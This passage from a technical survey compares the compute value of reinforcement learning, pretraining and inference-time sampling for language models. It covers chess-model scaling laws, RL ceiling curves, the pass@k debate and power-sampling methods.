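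Both theories leave out much of what makes RL on language models useful and compute-intensive. The mathematics of parity assumes that correct worked solutions already exist in the training text, so it can't describe RL that discovers a method nobody has written down. The model by Patel and colleagues treats decisions as independent, but an early mistake in a real solution can ruin every later step. It also assigns the same compute to an RL episode as to an SFT episode, and counts nothing for obtaining labels. A language model has to generate its whole attempt token by token, often several times for each problem, and its attempts may grow longer as training proceeds. Accounting for these differences would change the best division of compute, and researchers can measure by how much only if they vary pretraining and RL together.

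## Experiments that vary pretraining and RL compute

Varying pretraining and RL together takes a lot of compute, because each pretraining level needs its own base model and each combination needs its own RL run. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduced the compute needed by training small models on chess. A model with 20 million parameters can learn to solve some chess puzzles, while a language model of that size would fail at nearly every mathematics problem.

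### Chess models from pretraining to RL

The chess models went through the same stages as a language model, with moves in place of words. In pretraining, they learned to predict the next token in records of human games from the website Lichess. The vocabulary has 81 tokens, and each move consists of four: the piece, the square it leaves, the square it goes to and a marker for special cases such as check.

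For SFT, Shen and colleagues created reasoning traces in the same notation. A pretrained model proposed several continuations from a puzzle's starting position, a program joined them into one trace, and a chess engine picked the best continuation as the answer. The model then learned to predict the trace and the answer. In the RL stage, it wrote its own reasoning before each move and got a reward of 1 if it found every move of the puzzle's only solution, and 0 otherwise.

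The RL experiments used models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. For each size, Shen and colleagues took models with different amounts of pretraining, gave them all the same SFT, and ran RL for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. That produced 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

They measured the compute of every stage in FLOP. Pretraining takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. RL takes about 10: 2 for generating the token, 2 for a reference model that keeps the weights from drifting too far, and 6 for the update. This count includes generating attempts, which the analytical model by Patel and colleagues left out. It does not account for time, and the same number of FLOP may occupy a chip for longer in RL than in pretraining.

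### The joint law

Shen and colleagues summarise the runs in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) · (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the model's pass@1 on puzzles of medium difficulty. L is its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts human games outside its training data. C_RL is the compute used for RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference of 10²⁰ FLOP.

The first term, f(L), is the score that a model with loss L reaches when RL uses the reference compute. The fitted curve gives 14.2% at a loss of 0.55 and 24.2% at 0.50. The second term corrects for RL runs of other sizes. N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, and g(N, T) is the gain in score from each tenfold increase in RL compute. An RL run of 10¹⁹ FLOP uses a tenth of the reference compute, so the difference of the logarithms is −1 and the formula subtracts g.

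Pretraining loss predicted the score after RL very well. The rank correlation between them, ignoring the sign, was 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10²⁰, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. Loss predicted the score before RL less well. An exponential curve explained 98% of the variance in scores at the reference compute, but only 70% after SFT.

More pretraining also made RL more productive. Using ten times as many pretraining tokens increased the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points, while using ten times as many parameters increased it by only 0.4 to 1.4 points. The ranges come from refitting the law with one model size left out each time. The simplest assumption, that the gains from pretraining and RL just add up, therefore doesn't hold in chess.

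The relation between tokens and slope fails on easy puzzles. The models with 200 million and 680 million parameters soon solve most of these, so further RL can improve little and their slopes are small. Shen and colleagues therefore describe the law as a local trend for tests that the models are far from mastering.

They tested the law by predicting runs left out of the fit. The typical error was 1.0 percentage point when they used the model's measured loss, and 1.9 points when they first predicted the loss from N and T. When they left out a whole model size, the error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 points for the largest. At the losses in the table below, ten times more RL compute adds about two to four points, so the error in predicting one model's score can be as large as that gain.

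The reference compute of 10²⁰ FLOP is another weakness. Even if every attempt had been as long as the settings allowed, the smallest model could not have used more than about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 5,000 RL steps. Its score at 10²⁰ FLOP must therefore come from extending a straight line by more than a factor of ten in compute. Shen and colleagues saw scores level off only in the 20-million-parameter runs, so the extended lines probably overstate what small models would reach.

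### How much pretraining replaces a given amount of RL

Shen and colleagues do not convert RL compute into pretraining compute, but their published coefficients make it possible. The figures in this conversion are therefore a new calculation and not a result of theirs. They fitted f separately for several RL budgets, and two of these curves are

- with 10¹⁸ FLOP of RL: R = 0.0198 + 214.95 · e^(−14.58 L)
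- with 10¹⁹ FLOP of RL: R = 0.0257 + 157.50 · e^(−13.57 L)

Suppose a developer has a model with a pretraining loss of 0.55 and wants to know how much more pretraining would have the same effect as raising RL compute from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

1. The second curve gives the score with the larger RL budget, which is 11.6%. With the smaller budget, the model scores 9.1%.
2. The first curve reaches 11.6% at a loss of 0.529. So the developer has to lower the loss from 0.550 to 0.529 while leaving RL compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP.
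3. Pretraining can't lower the loss below a floor of about 0.412, because human moves are not fully predictable. In compute-optimal training, the part above the floor shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.252), where C is pretraining compute. The exponent is αβ/(α + β), with the fitted values α = 0.401 for parameters and β = 0.679 for tokens.
4. The part above the floor has to fall from 0.138 to 0.117. This takes (0.138/0.117)^(1/0.252), or about 1.9 times as much pretraining compute.

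The exchange rate for this step is 1/log₁₀ 1.9, or about 3.5. The table repeats the calculation for two other losses and for a second tenfold increase in RL. The last column shows how much more pretraining a developer would need in order to skip RL altogether. That calculation replaces the first curve with the one Shen and colleagues fitted to scores after SFT, R = 14.62 · 10^(−4.30 L).

| Pretraining loss | Score with 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP of RL | Pretraining factor that replaces RL from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ | Pretraining factor that replaces RL from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ | Pretraining factor that replaces all RL up to 10¹⁹ |
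|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 5.4%, 7.2%, 9.0% | 1.9 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 0.55 | 9.1%, 11.6%, 14.2% | 1.9 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 16.6%, 20.4%, 24.2% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 390 |

For a single tenfold increase in RL, the exchange rate lies between 3.0 and 4.2. It is higher for the second increase than for the first, and lowest for the best-pretrained model. Ord's estimate of 3 for OpenAI's models is at the bottom of this range, but results from a board game with 81 tokens can't confirm it.

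The effect of the whole RL stage varies far more across the three models. It is equivalent to a fivefold increase in pretraining compute for the weakest and a 390-fold increase for the strongest. To match 20.4% without RL, the strongest model would need a loss of 0.432, which is close to the floor, where each further reduction takes an enormous amount of compute. The result is also very sensitive to the position of the floor. Shen and colleagues give a margin of 0.009 in either direction, which alone could change the factor of 390 to anything from about 130 to 2,900. With 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, the required loss would be 0.414, and the calculation no longer gives a meaningful number.

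So even within one game and one training recipe, the exchange rate and the CEG of RL both depend on how good the base model is and how much RL it has already had. A developer told that RL is worth "ten times the pretraining" needs to know which model and RL budget the figure describes.

The last column probably overstates the alignment tax, because its baseline is a weak predictor. Shen and colleagues also tried SFT on the solutions alone, without written reasoning, and got higher pass@1 than with reasoning. They used the version with reasoning because it produced a wider range of correct answers for RL to work with. They also found that they had mistakenly left out an adjustment for longer inputs, and that applying it raised SFT scores, particularly for small models. A developer who gave up RL would train on the solutions alone and apply the adjustment.

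### The best share of compute for RL

When compute is divided only between pretraining and RL, Ord's rule gives RL 1/(1 + k) of the total, where k is the exchange rate. RL's share is 25% at a rate of 3 and 20% at a rate of 4.

Shen and colleagues used the joint law to search for the best split of compute between pretraining and RL at many budgets. The best model size grew with the budget, and the best share for RL rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to about 28% for a 680-million-parameter model. These shares are consistent with the exchange rates in the table, as expected, because both come from the same fitted curves.

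Their actual runs show a steeper rise. For the 20-million-parameter model, the RL share at which runs first reached the best score for their total compute rose from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones. By the formula above, these shares would correspond to exchange rates of 19 and about 2. Because the model's size is fixed, additional pretraining can only mean training on more games, and a small model eventually learns little from them. Moving compute to RL therefore becomes worthwhile sooner than it would for a developer who can also enlarge the model.

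At small budgets, starting RL earlier did not make up for the weaker base model. In the theory of the parity task, RL was similarly limited to building on a method the model had already learned in pretraining.

Getting the share of compute spent on RL slightly wrong makes little difference. Shen and colleagues found that the splits predicted to score within 0.1 or 0.5 percentage points of the best covered a wide range of RL shares. This range moved upwards as total compute increased, so the trend towards a larger RL share is more reliable than any particular percentage.

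### What RL changed in the chess models

RL improved the smallest model's pass@16, the share of puzzles it solved at least once in sixteen attempts, mostly early in training. For larger models, pass@16 hardly changed and sometimes fell slightly. Spending compute on more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than spending the same compute on RL. Measured by pass@16, the CEG of RL on the larger models is therefore close to 1, although RL clearly raised their pass@1.

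This might suggest that RL merely sharpens the model, making already likely moves even more likely. Shen and colleagues tested this directly. Under pure sharpening, the probability of each move after RL would be proportional to its probability before RL, raised to some power α above 1. With α = 2, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become about 78%, 20% and 2%. The order of the moves never changes, so if a wrong move was the most likely before RL, it would become even more likely.

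For a 50-million-parameter model, the best single value of the power α rose from 1.05 after 50 RL steps to 1.35 after 750. RL sharpened the model's move probabilities on average, but a single power explained only 17% of the difference between the probabilities before and after RL. The best value also varied widely between puzzles.

RL's other effects depended on puzzle difficulty. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's three most likely. On harder ones, it more often raised correct moves with a probability below 5% into the top three. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model put about 95% of its probability on a wrong move and almost none on the right one. SFT spread the probability over many moves, and RL then made the right move the most likely. But RL also strengthened wrong moves more often on hard puzzles, including one in this puzzle.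 Shen and colleagues think this mixture explains why pass@1 improved without a similar gain in pass@16.

RL changed the models' written reasoning in a similarly limited way. The models considered better moves and more alternatives, but they did not look further ahead and still seldom worked out a long solution in advance.

For the alignment tax, it matters how much of the improvement comes from moves the model already made fairly often. Sampling several answers and selecting the best could recover those moves without RL, but could hardly recover a move the model almost never proposes. In chess, RL produced both kinds of improvement, in proportions that varied with puzzle difficulty. The same question underlies a dispute about whether base language models match RL-trained ones when many answers are sampled (large k).

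### Ceilings and recipes

The joint law uses a straight line because most of the chess runs ended before their scores levelled off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied much longer RL runs on language models and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches as RL compute C increases. C_mid is the RL compute at which the model has made half the total gain. The exponent B sets how steeply the score rises around that point.

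They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They measured scores on 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection. In the longest run, the S-shaped curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted the scores up to 100,000. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 100%, while the S-shaped curve predicted 64.5%, close to where the scores levelled off.

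The last column of the table gives the factor by which RL compute must increase to take a model from 10% to 90% of its total gain. This factor is 81^(1/B), so it depends only on B.

| Training run | C_mid in GPU-hours | B | Ceiling A | Increase in RL compute from 10% to 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model, standard settings | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% | 10 times |
| Longer answers | 11,272 | 1.89 | 64.5% | 10 times |
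| Larger batches | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% | 13 times |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger model | 4,242 | 1.65 | 71.0% | 14 times |
| 8B model trained on mathematics and code, score on code | 1,675 | 1.09 | 61.5% | 56 times |

In the mathematics runs, a little more than a tenfold increase in RL compute produces most of the improvement. After that, matching a given increase in pretraining compute takes far more RL compute. With the standard settings, a model at ten times C_mid has made 98.8% of its gain, so no amount of further RL could match even a small improvement from pretraining. The lower end of these curves is less certain, because Khatri and colleagues left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of most fits.

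OpenAI's graphs instead show a nearly straight line over three or four tenfold increases in compute. One likely reason is that Khatri and colleagues kept the model, the training problems and the settings fixed during each run. A company that scales up RL also collects harder problems and allows longer answers, and both can raise the ceiling before the model gets close to it. The long straight line may consist of parts of several S-shaped curves. If so, Ord's exchange rate describes how fast a company improved its whole RL programme, including gains that more compute alone would not have produced.

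The recipe affects both the ceiling and the steepness. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Replacing DAPO, a common loss function, with either of two newer ones also raised it considerably. On a test where ten times more pretraining adds ten points, the nine points from more precise arithmetic would equal the gain from multiplying pretraining compute by eight, though the change doesn't involve more RL. Other choices, such as how to average the loss, mainly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

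Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into ScaleRL, the recipe that Epoch AI cited as evidence that RL has become more efficient. When they reversed one choice at a time, the ceilings stayed within their two-percentage-point margin of error, and the runs differed mainly in efficiency. A weak recipe can therefore gain a lot from a single correction that would hardly matter in a strong one. This supports Epoch AI's argument, but it also means that a better recipe does not improve the exchange rate by a fixed amount.

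The larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and passed the smaller model's score with a sixth of the RL compute. This fits the finding in chess that a better base model improves what RL can achieve. Shen and colleagues could estimate ceilings for the 20-million-parameter chess models; these ranged from 12% to 47%, and lower pretraining loss was associated with a higher ceiling. But the two language models differ in architecture and training data as well as size, so the ten-point difference between their ceilings can't be converted into pretraining compute.

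An S-shaped curve and a straight line can be hard to tell apart within the measured range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both to RL runs, and each explained more than 99% of the variance on average. Predictions from the two fits were reliable up to about twice the fitted compute in mathematics and less reliable in coding and planning. Ord's estimate involves a much larger increase, of a millionfold.

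In *EvoLM*, Qi and colleagues (2025) examined trade-offs between pretraining, continued pretraining, SFT and RL, and found that the gains from post-training can level off as pretraining and RL compute increase. Shen and colleagues offer an explanation based on their law. Each further increase in pretraining lowers the loss by less, and since loss largely determines the score after RL, that score also improves by less. Levelling off therefore doesn't necessarily mean that heavy pretraining makes a model harder to improve with RL.

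### Rewards during pretraining

Some researchers have moved RL into pretraining itself, and one such experiment compared it with ordinary next-token training at equal compute. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, had a model write a short piece of reasoning before predicting the next token of an ordinary text. The reward is

r = log p(next token | text, reasoning) − log p̄(next token | text)

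where p̄ comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without the reasoning. The reward is positive when the reasoning made the actual next token more probable. No program has to check an answer, so the method, called RLP, works on web pages and textbooks as well as on mathematics problems.

The reasoning makes each document take far more compute to train on. The researchers chose only one position per document, and the model writes up to sixteen pieces of reasoning there, each up to 2,048 tokens long. Hatamizadeh and colleagues calculate that RLP on 170 million input tokens uses as much compute as continued pretraining on 6 billion. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, with both methods on the same reasoning dataset.

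| Training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Mathematics | Science | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 34.5 | 34.2 |
| Continued pretraining, 170 million tokens | 37.1 | 35.8 | 35.0 |
| Continued pretraining, 6 billion tokens | 43.9 | 37.7 | 38.0 |
| RLP, 170 million input tokens | 49.8 | 42.5 | 43.4 |

At equal compute, RLP scored 5.3 points higher overall. The two runs of continued pretraining also allow a rough estimate of how many tokens it would need to catch up, though Hatamizadeh and colleagues do not make one. If the score kept rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, matching RLP overall would take about 500 times 6 billion tokens. The factor would be about 20 for mathematics alone and more than 5,000 for science. These estimates are unreliable because they extrapolate far beyond two data points.

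The baseline may also have been weak. In a separate experiment with a billion tokens of general text, continued pretraining lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 50 to 42, while RLP raised it to 56. A developer could probably get better results from continued pretraining with the same compute.

In that second experiment, RLP was 5.2 points ahead of continued pretraining on the same number of tokens, but its lead fell to 2.6 points after both models went through the same SFT and RL with verifiable rewards. The later stages apparently teach some of what RLP teaches, so RLP's multiplier is smaller for a developer who will use RL anyway. The larger difference is relevant to a developer who wants to avoid RL, but they can't use RLP as a substitute, because it produces a reward-optimising agent even though its reward measures only prediction.

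Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared RLP with Reinforcement Pre-Training, an earlier method by Dong and colleagues (2025). The earlier method also has the model reason before predicting a token, but it rewards only correct predictions and first uses a smaller model to select tokens that are hard to predict. With equal compute, RLP averaged 42.9 and Reinforcement Pre-Training 35.7. With equal input tokens, the averages were much closer, at 43.4 and 41.7. These results show that the design of the reward matters, but they can't be used to estimate an exchange rate between RL and pretraining compute because neither comparison includes ordinary pretraining.

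*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) questions the separation between pretraining and RL that every exchange rate assumes. It starts from a form of RL that, like STaR, is next-token training on the model's own correct attempts. Each correct attempt is weighted by 1/p, where p is the share of attempts at that problem that are correct, so if four of sixteen attempts are correct, each of the four counts four times. Because this form of RL is next-token training, a single run can mix the weighted attempts with ordinary documents and worked solutions in any proportion.

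Song and colleagues pretrained a 124-million-parameter model on 20 billion tokens and then trained it on reasoning puzzles. In the mixed version, they added worked solutions to the last part of pretraining and kept them in the mixture during RL. This version reached higher pass@1 and pass@16 than training in separate stages with the same total compute. They compared the best result at each budget across all the versions they tried, so the size of the advantage depends partly on how thoroughly they searched each kind of training. If the advantage holds for larger models, an exchange rate measured with separate stages will understate what a given amount of RL compute can do in a well-designed mixture.

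### From chess to large language models

Shen and colleagues repeated part of their study with a language model with about one billion parameters. They pretrained it on up to 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a collection of mathematical web pages, and saved 14 checkpoints. They then trained each checkpoint with SFT on worked solutions and RL on 24,900 mathematics problems. As before, lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute grew almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens.

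This makes it likely that the general pattern holds beyond chess. However, the experiment can't test the effect of model size, because all the checkpoints have the same number of parameters. Shen and colleagues present the experiment as a qualitative case study.

The numbers from chess transfer to language much less well than the pattern does, partly because loss falls faster with compute in chess. Ten times more compute-optimal pretraining removes about 44% of the loss above the floor in chess, while the exponents that Shen and colleagues quote for language imply about 30%. If everything else in the conversion stayed the same, this difference would lower the exchange rates from 3.0–4.2 to 1.8–2.5, which would make RL look considerably better.

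The choice of pretraining data has a similar effect. The chess models were pretrained only on chess, and most of the mathematics model's text was mathematical. The CEG refers to ordinary pretraining, where far less of the text helps with any one test. Both experiments therefore probably make pretraining look more useful than it would be for a general language model, at least on a narrow benchmark.

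Other features of chess favour RL. A program can check every move exactly, each puzzle has one solution, and solving it requires no knowledge of the world. Shen and colleagues warn against reading their coefficients as predictions for language models. RL should be worth less pretraining compute on tasks where rewards are less reliable or success depends mainly on knowing facts.

The longest chess pretraining runs used 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is nearly eight million times as high. The joint law was already noticeably less accurate when it predicted the 680-million-parameter model from models less than a third of its size. Researchers can reasonably use it to plan runs a few times larger than the chess runs. A frontier model developer would have to repeat the experiment on a family of its own base models, using the same RL recipe for each.

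## Predictive models improved by sampling and selection

A developer who gives up RL can compensate with more inference compute as well as more pretraining. Without changing the base model's weights, the developer can sample several answers and select one, or use a sampling method that favours answers to which the model assigns high probability. The alignment tax is then mainly the extra compute needed for each answer.

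How well sampling and selection can work depends on how much of the ability the base model already has. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes post-training as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviour that pretraining already produced, and points out that RL on a few thousand mathematics prompts can achieve more than fine-tuning on millions of examples. The opposing view is that post-training teaches new skills, which no amount of sampling from the base model would reveal.

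### When base models overtake RL-trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after RL. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six mathematics benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME 2024. They also tested models on programming and on problems with images, but most of these models had been through instruction tuning or distillation before RL.

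The RL-trained models did better with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of samples. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points with 128 samples per problem. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, including all 19 that its RL-trained version solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model find its existing solutions more often without teaching it new ones.

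The base model's lead is less clear in their most controlled experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, then tested it on another 821 from the same collection and on MATH500, a set of 500 easier competition problems.

| RL steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
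| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps of RL, the base model and the RL-trained model scored almost the same at 256 samples. On MATH500, the RL-trained model was slightly ahead, as were the models that Yue and colleagues trained with five other RL algorithms. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on Omni-MATH by about three points but lowered pass@256 by more than four. Much of the base model's advantage at 256 samples therefore came from continuing RL past 150 steps.

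### Lucky guesses and problems that only RL solves

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) objects to pass@k as a measure because, as k grows, it approaches 100% for any model with some chance of producing the right answer, however small. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve 64% of them within 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain the results. They removed the 12 AIME problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and the curves kept their shape. They also read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. At least one solution had valid reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on AIME. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a random program rarely passes a full set of unit tests.

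*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@k, which counts a correct answer only if a language model judges the reasoning behind it to be correct too. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) reports that such judges did not reliably detect errors inserted into the steps, and that their verdicts depended mostly on whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer. CoT-Pass@k therefore can't settle the dispute.

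A second group of critics accepts pass@k as a measure but disputes that RL adds nothing. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during RL. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had not solved in 256 samples, but it stopped solving others, and these losses increasingly hid the gains. When the researchers restricted updates to problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that longer training can make initially rare solutions more likely. Yue and colleagues saw the opposite over 450 steps, so the outcome probably depends on which problems a developer trains on.

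Tasks that involve several dependent steps may also differ from mathematics. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter chat model to search a collection of documents. Some questions required two searches, with the second depending on what the first had found. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the RL-trained model solved 81 and the original model 77. The two models differed on six questions, of which the RL-trained model solved five. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 22% of the time. The evidence for a gain is stronger in the comparison with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same 200 training problems, where the RL-trained model solved nine of the ten questions on which the RL and SFT models differed.

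The clearest counterexample is a model in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) that takes images as input. It solved no mazes with five or more steps, or with two or more turns, in up to 512 attempts. After RL, it succeeded on about 10% of mazes with two turns. The base model's failures don't prove that it could never solve these mazes, because even 512 failures on one maze are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.6% per attempt. But a developer would have to sample far more than anyone tested to find a solution.

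### From pass@k to a usable answer

A user who needs a single answer must have a way to find a correct one among the samples. Unit tests can do this for programs, and proof checkers can do it for formal proofs. A benchmark can check answers to ordinary mathematics problems only because its designers already know the solutions. Yue and colleagues therefore present pass@k as a measure of what a model could solve, not as a way to use the model.

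Suppose a base model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. The chance that 32 samples contain at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.95³² ≈ 81%, but on average only 1.6 of the 32 are correct. If the model gives one particular wrong answer in 20% of attempts, about 6.4 samples agree on that answer. Under majority voting, the correct answer would beat it only about 2% of the time. With more samples, the wrong answer becomes even more likely to win.

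An imperfect checker limits how much sampling can help. If a model is right 5% of the time and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 10% of wrong ones, the accepted answers include 5% of all samples that are right and 9.5% that are wrong. An answer picked at random from the accepted ones is then right about 34% of the time. Sampling a thousand answers instead of 32 would not raise this figure, because the numbers of right and wrong accepted answers grow in proportion. So a base model whose pass@k is above an RL-trained model's pass@1 can replace the RL-trained model only on tasks with a good enough checker.

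### Sampling from a sharpened distribution

In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried to do without a checker. They reasoned that if RL mostly makes likely solutions more likely, a sampler might achieve the same effect directly. Their target is the power distribution, in which the probability of a whole answer x is proportional to p(x)^α, where p is the base model's probability. They set α to 4.

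Sampling from the power distribution differs from sampling at a low temperature, a common setting that makes likely tokens more likely at each step without accounting for what follows. For example, suppose an answer can open in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 45% and only one continuation. Opening B has a probability of 55% and two continuations, which give two complete answers with a probability of 27.5% each. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling picks A with probability 0.45⁴/(0.45⁴ + 0.55⁴), or 31%. The power distribution picks A with probability 0.45⁴/(0.45⁴ + 2 × 0.275⁴), or 78%, because A leads to the single most likely answer.

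Nobody can compute the power distribution exactly, since that would require the probabilities of all possible answers. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between the probabilities of two candidates:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
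3. The algorithm accepts the new version x′ in place of the old version x with probability min(1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)]), where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current text is x.
4. After ten such attempts, the model adds another block and the process repeats, until the answer is complete or reaches 3,072 tokens.

The table gives some of the results. HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems, and the RL-trained models had practised only on mathematics.

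| Model and method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, ordinary sampling | 40.0% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, low temperature | 47.8% | 58.5% | 29.3% |
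| Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling | 50.8% | 73.2% | 36.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GRPO | 40.6% | 13.4% | 35.9% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, power sampling recovered 86% of GRPO's gain on MATH500. Low temperature alone recovered 54% without extra compute, so much of what RL seemed to add was the removal of unlikely tokens. Power sampling did better than GRPO on HumanEval, but a developer who wanted a programming model would have run RL on programming. The comparison for Phi-3.5-mini provides little evidence, because RL hardly improved its mathematics and made its programming worse.

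Karan and Du estimate that their sampler generates N · T/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of rewrites per block, T the length of the answer and B the length of a block. With N = 10, T = 679 and B = 192, the formula gives 8.84 times. It leaves out the first draft and a term of N/4, which both matter for answers this short. Including them raises the estimate to about 12 times.

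### Harder problems and cheaper samplers

The answers in that experiment were short with or without RL, averaging 600 tokens for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math base model and 671 after GRPO. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested power sampling in a case where RL lengthens the reasoning. GRPO lengthened Qwen3-4B-Base's answers to AIME problems from 3,248 to 6,504 tokens and raised the model's score on 120 problems from 10.0% to 19.3%.

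Power sampling scored 9.6% on AIME 2024 and 13.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 16.7% and 13.3% for greedy decoding and 23.1% and 22.9% for the RL-trained model. Power sampling left 22% of answers without a final result, compared with 12% for ordinary sampling. On MATH-500, it gained only 2.4 points over sampling at a moderately low temperature, while RL gained 13.3.

Zhang and colleagues then let the base model write the answers but used the RL-trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed. They differed at about 4% of positions, and swapping those tokens recovered 90.5% of RL's gain on AIME. This method can't replace RL, since it needs the RL-trained model at every step. But it shows that RL changed a small number of decisions, and that strengthening the base model's own preferences doesn't produce the same decisions. That agrees with the evidence from chess that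 RL is not uniform sharpening.

One of those decisions was the RL-trained model's opening word, "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin its answers the same way raised its score from 10.0% to 13.2%, about 35% of RL's gain. A cue this simple makes a good baseline for a predictor, although Zhang and colleagues found it by looking at an RL-trained model.

Other researchers have worked on making power sampling more efficient. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports less than a tenth of the latency of Karan and Du's sampler, and scores that match GRPO on MATH500, HumanEval and GPQA. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many partial answers in parallel and drops the less promising ones. It was the most accurate training-free method in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark.

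However, the designers' explanation of why these methods work is doubtful. In *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026), plain best-of-n outperformed Karan and Du's sampler on MATH500. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that the samplers do not get close to the power distribution with realistic amounts of compute. They also built a simple substitute that writes sixteen partial answers, keeps the four most probable every 64 tokens, and continues from four copies of each. It scored 70.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, against 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling.

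Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution more closely. With the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the answers became too short to be useful, because a short text usually has a higher total probability than a long one. The earlier samplers avoided this problem only because they did not match the power distribution closely.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that power sampling lowered the accuracy of majority voting in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. Suppose three different solutions, each with a probability of 12%, lead to the correct answer, and one with a probability of 20% leads to a wrong answer. The correct answer wins an ordinary vote by 36% to 20%. Power sampling with α = 4 makes the wrong solution 7.7 times as likely as each correct one, so the wrong answer gets about 72% of the votes cast for the two answers.

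### Conditioning on a high return

Another way to get better actions from a predictor is to ask for a high reward, as users of decision transformers do. *RvS* (2021) describes a family of methods that use supervised learning for offline RL, in which a system learns only from a fixed record of past attempts. The model learns to predict each action from the situation and the outcome that followed, such as the average reward over the rest of the attempt.

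Bayes' rule gives the result for a model that has learned this perfectly. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes it, in slightly different notation, as

β(a | x, R) = β(a | x) · f(R | x, a) / f(R | x)

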